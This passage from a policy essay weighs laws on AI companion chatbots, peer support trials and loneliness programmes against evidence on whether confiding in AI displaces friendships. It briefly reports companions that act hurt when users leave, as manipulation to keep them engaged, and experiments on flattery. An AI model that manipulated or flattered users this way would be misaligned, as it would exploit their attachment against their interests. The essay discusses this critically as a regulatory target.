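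Reminders may not do much even when people see them. In 2024 NPR reported on internal TikTok documents showing that average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107 with a prompt that appeared after an hour's use. California's limits for minors should reduce use more, because they will hold unless a parent changes them, whereas TikTok users could dismiss the prompt. California could survey teenagers before and after July 2027 to find out whether those whose sessions end at one hour then talk to a friend or open another app.

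### The friend in the legislation

The California Senate Judiciary Committee writes that SB 243 responded partly to concerns about "real-world relationships", but none of the duties in SB 243 addresses such relationships. SB 1119 and New York's new law both forbid chatbots to discourage a child from seeking help from professionals or "appropriate" adults. Neither mentions friends, who might need the child's help in turn.

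The laws involve another person only in an emergency. California may require a message to a parent, and China requires a call to the emergency contact when a user's life is in danger. If Ana had named Joyce as her contact under China's rule, Joyce would not hear about an ordinary bad night and would be called only if Ana's life were in danger.

A company could comply with every US provision described here even if its adult users stopped phoning one another. That does not make these laws failures, because they were written to prevent deaths and deception.

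### Paying peer supporters

A peer support worker is someone in recovery employed by a health service or charity to help others with similar problems. In 2007 the US government told states that Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, could cover this work if the workers were trained, certified and supervised. The Government Accountability Office found that 37 states covered peer support for adults with addictions in 2018.

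The trials had mixed results for patients. In England, Sonia Johnson and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned 441 people leaving the care of mental health crisis teams either to work through a recovery workbook with a peer support worker or to receive the workbook by post. Over the next year, 29% of the first group and 38% of the second needed acute care again. Steve Gillard and colleagues (2022) tested peer support for 590 people leaving English psychiatric wards and found no significant difference in readmissions. About half of each group returned to hospital within a year. The patients in the second trial had been ill enough to be admitted to a ward, which may be why the support made less difference.

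Both trials randomly assigned patients, not workers, so neither can show how the job affects workers. The best evidence on helpers still comes from the Hong Kong volunteers, and it may not apply to paid staff. A wage and a supervisor may protect a worker from some of the strain that crisis-line volunteers described. But a worker with a full caseload has less choice about whom to help, and that choice seems to be part of what makes helping worthwhile.

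In paid peer support, the patient also receives help without giving it. Replacing the chatbot with a person who understands may be very valuable, but Ana would be a client and nobody would phone her on Saturday. The support becomes reciprocal only if clients go on to help others, as newcomers do in AA.

### Groups, volunteering and loneliness programmes

Governments can't easily fund AA itself, because under its traditions groups should support themselves and decline outside contributions. They can instead pay for twelve-step facilitation, which did better than other established treatments in the Cochrane review. It also leads patients to meetings where they can eventually help others, at no further cost to the state. No other public spending discussed here has stronger trial evidence for people with drinking problems.

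For people without an addiction, the nearest equivalent is social prescribing, in which a doctor or "link worker" refers a patient to a community activity such as a choir, a gardening project or volunteering. A 2022 review by Bridget Kiely and colleagues in *BMJ Open* found only eight controlled studies of link workers, and most of those that measured quality of life found no improvement. The review covered referrals of every kind, so it can't show the effect of referring people to volunteering specifically.

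The Hong Kong trial suggests such a role could help, but perhaps only while it lasts. A programme that trained people, gave them somebody to phone for half a year and then closed would probably lose most of its gains, as the trial did. The trial also included only people who had agreed to volunteer, and a doctor can't assume that a lonely patient will agree.

The World Health Organization's Commission on Social Connection reported in June 2025 that about one person in six is lonely, and called for national policies, better measurement and more research on what works. Brookings notes that Britain appointed a minister for loneliness in 2018 and that South Korea offers young adults stipends to go outside. Brookings also argues for "relational infrastructure", such as schools that train teachers to build relationships, but doesn't cite trials of those proposals. Most loneliness programmes try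 to bring people company, but a person can have company without anyone needing their help.

### Whether the evidence justifies restricting adults

One argument for restricting adults' use of AI confidants is that, unlike most private habits, it may affect other people. If helping benefits the helper, Ana's choice to confide in a chatbot also affects Joyce, who had no say in it. Telling Ana about the risks won't solve this, because she may reasonably decide that the chatbot is better for her. Nearly all the experiments on flattery and preference were also done with adults, so there is no obvious reason to think the effects are limited to minors.

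The evidence for that argument is weak on the questions that matter most for a restriction. Nobody knows how many adults' conversations with AI replace conversations with people, or how much a friend loses when someone doesn't call. The gains from a restriction are therefore uncertain, but it is fairly certain to hurt people such as the disabled woman who kept mostly to her home, or anybody who is awake at 3 a.m. with no one to call. Restricting chatbots also wouldn't give friends to the people who have none. Brookings reports that 12% of American adults had no close friends in 2021, compared with 3% in 1990.

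Politicians have been cautious about restricting companion chatbots, even for minors. In 2025 Governor Newsom vetoed the California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025), which would have kept children from companion chatbots foreseeably capable of certain harmful behaviours, because he thought it might amount to a ban on minors using them.

Still, protections for children are already starting to affect adults. In New York, from January, a company must check an adult's age, rather than take their word for it, before offering features prohibited for children. At least one method of checking must avoid government identification or preserve anonymity. In California, a company that doesn't establish its users' ages will have to apply most of the children's protections to everybody. Adults who confide in a chatbot because nobody will know may strongly dislike an age check.

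De Freitas proposes regulating the features of AI companions instead of users' attachment to them, since attachment can be beneficial. An auditor would ask whether a feature supports users or makes it harder for them to leave. Under that test, a companion could still be warm and available all night, but it couldn't act hurt when the user said goodbye. This is the easiest restriction on adults to defend because it doesn't depend on whether AI support displaces human support. Manipulating people into staying is wrong even if they would otherwise be watching television instead of spending time with others, and users lose little when the manipulation stops.

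Stricter rules would need better data, which the current laws won't produce. From July 2027, companies covered by SB 243 must report how many times they referred users to crisis services. SB 1119's audits check compliance, and the full reports sent to the attorney general are confidential. China's providers must assess the number and ages of their users and how long users stay, but the results go to the authorities. None of these figures would show whether people who confide in an AI phone their friends less.

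A law could require large companies to let independent researchers run trials with users who consent, for instance by randomly giving some of them a companion that suggests calling a friend. The researchers would have to ask users about calls made and received, since company logs record only conversations with the AI. They should also ask the friends, with their permission. Such trials would cost far less than restricting companion use for millions of adults, and would do those adults much less harm if the displacement argument turned out to be wrong.
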